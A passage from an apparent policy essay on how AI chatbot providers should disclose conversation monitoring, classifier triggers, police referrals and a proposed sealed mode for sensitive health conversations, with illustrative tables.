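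Keeping the classifier's triggers secret also causes problems. A nurse banned for asking about overdoses can't defend herself if she doesn't know which conversation led to the ban, and outsiders can't tell whether the classifier treats nurses unfairly. The provider can reduce both problems by naming the rule and the conversation in the ban notice, having a person read the appeal, and letting independent testers examine the classifier in confidence. The triggers won't stay secret anyway, because every blocked request gives users a clue about them.

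#### The cost to lawful users

A notice shown to everybody reaches far more harmless users than offenders. Suppose the 100,000 conversations at the small service in the first section each came from a different user. The provider can put a notice in every chat window or show a warning only after a flag. Assume that either message stops a tenth of the offenders who see it, but that the notice leads 1 per cent of the harmless users who see it to give up a lawful question, while the more alarming warning leads 20 per cent to do so.

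| | Notice to everybody | Warning after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders who see it | 200 | 160 |
| Harmless users who see it | 99,800 | 240 |
| Offenders who stop | 20 | 16 |
| Harmless users who give up a question | 998 | 48 |
| Questions lost for each offender who stops | 50 | 3 |

The difference in who sees each message is real, although the percentages are invented. Losing fifty questions may be acceptable if it prevents a serious fraud, but not if it prevents one rude role-play. The questions also differ in value, since one might come from a bored novelist and another from a parent whose child has swallowed something.

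A warning after a flag has drawbacks too, though smaller ones. It never reaches the 40 offenders whom the classifier missed, and the other 160 learn from it that their wording didn't get past the classifier. It may also come too late, as the banners on hacked computers perhaps did. A provider may therefore want a mild general notice as well.

The wording of the general notice affects how much it alarms users. They could take "We monitor your conversations" to mean that employees read everything. It would be more exact to say that software checks all conversations and people read a small share of them. The provider should test that wording too, because it could frighten users who had never thought about reviewers.

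### When the company calls the police

A report to the police is the most serious consequence of a flag for the user and the hardest to explain in advance. The test in OpenAI's April 2026 policy is an imminent and credible risk to others, which is deliberately flexible.

That flexibility makes the outcome depend on who decides. About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account, according to The Next Web (2026), and some recommended contacting the Canadian police. Company leaders decided against it. OpenAI later wrote to Canadian ministers that it had refined its criteria with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. It also promised to look at how open it was about its reports to police.

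On 30 October 2026 OpenAI published *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, which reports more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in three months. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) summarises the new measures in the report. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation that shows signs of a fixation on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several conversations end this way. OpenAI doesn't define those signs.

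Leaving the signs undefined makes sense, although users will learn something about them each time a chat is ended. Another measure avoids this problem by applying to everyone. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Users then have less incentive to invent a reason, because it won't get them more detail. Historians and journalists with true reasons won't get more detail either.

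The referral figure is much less useful. Rijo notes that OpenAI doesn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI claims the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but links to only two news reports as support. The figure may not deter many people either. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 200 referrals in a quarter come to about one for every four million users. The chance of referral must be far higher for someone planning an attack, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many such people there are.

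Anthropic faces a similar complaint. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) points out that the company reported two users to the police within six weeks without having published a threshold for doing so. One of the users had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive.

Publishing a checklist for police referrals could teach dangerous people to stay just below the threshold. A general test such as "imminent and credible" carries little of that risk, and publishing it lets outsiders judge whether the company followed it. Each report should also give the number of cases investigators considered for referral, the number they referred, and the number the police found groundless. The last figure matters because a mistaken referral can bring armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a story or asking for help with violent thoughts.

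### A sealed mode for sensitive conversations

A provider could also monitor some conversations less. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis proposes a clearly labelled "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health and mental wellbeing. The provider wouldn't train models on these conversations or use them for advertising, and it would delete them quickly. Anything the chatbot remembered from them would stay out of ordinary chats. Employees could read a conversation only in exceptional cases, under set criteria, and each access would be recorded. Independent reviewers would check the system periodically.

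Unlike today's temporary chats, the mode would limit what the provider can do with a conversation. Christakis argues that the technology exists, citing Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests on servers built so that Apple can't see the data.

Offenders could use the mode too. Someone planning a poisoning could pose as a worried patient and ask about doses. Christakis allows narrow safety exceptions, so a classifier could still screen sealed conversations and pass on only the most serious cases. But every exception weakens the promise of confidentiality. The women who feared prosecution over abortion would want to know who could read their conversations, and a court might still order the provider to hand over whatever it had kept.

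Sealing also affects prevalence figures. Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations, including 200 cases of misuse, and 5,000 harmless conversations and 50 of the misuse cases move into the sealed mode. The remaining log has 150 cases in 94,950 conversations, so the measured rate falls from 0.20 to 0.16 per cent even though the total amount of misuse hasn't changed. The provider could prevent this by running the same classifier inside the sealed system and releasing only monthly totals. But it couldn't easily check the classifier's mistakes unless some users let reviewers read their sealed conversations, and those users probably wouldn't be typical.

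Christakis also suggests notifying users when the provider passes a conversation to a human reviewer, or giving them a log of who has had access. This would make monitoring visible to the people it affects without alarming everyone else. But a notice could also prompt an attacker to act sooner or a fraudster to destroy evidence. Delaying the notice until the case closes would avoid most of that harm, and the police could ask for a longer delay in a criminal investigation.

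### Making the decisions in order

Some of these decisions depend on others. For example, a provider can't use Lazear's argument to place its checks until it knows how strong its penalties are. It also needs several months of figures from before each change, or it won't be able to recognise the warning signs below.

| Decision | A reasonable starting point | Signs that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
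| 1. How to disclose that monitoring exists | A short notice in the chat window about both software and human review | Surveys find that few users know, or lawful questions on sensitive subjects drop |
| 2. How much to reveal about what it looks for | Forbidden conduct with examples, but no scores or trigger words | Scores bunch below the threshold, or many people win appeals because the rule was unclear |
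| 3. What to state about consequences | The range of penalties and a general test for calling the police | Reviewers disagree about similar cases, or the police find many referrals groundless |
| 4. Where to place checks | Even and unannounced if the penalty is strong enough, otherwise extra announced checks on the worst harms | Random audits find misuse growing where checks are few |
| 5. When to tell an individual user | Reasons at the time of a ban, and notice of human review after the case closes | Users send reworded requests soon after each notice |
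| 6. Whether to offer a sealed mode | A trial limited to health, with screening for the most serious harm | Victims' reports lead back to sealed conversations, or worried users still stay away |

Whatever the provider decides about the fourth question, random audits should continue in every category, because without them the provider can't see misuse growing in the gaps in its monitoring. The second decision needs the most caution because it is the hardest to reverse. A provider can always publish more about its classifier later, but it can't make users forget a trigger they have already learned.
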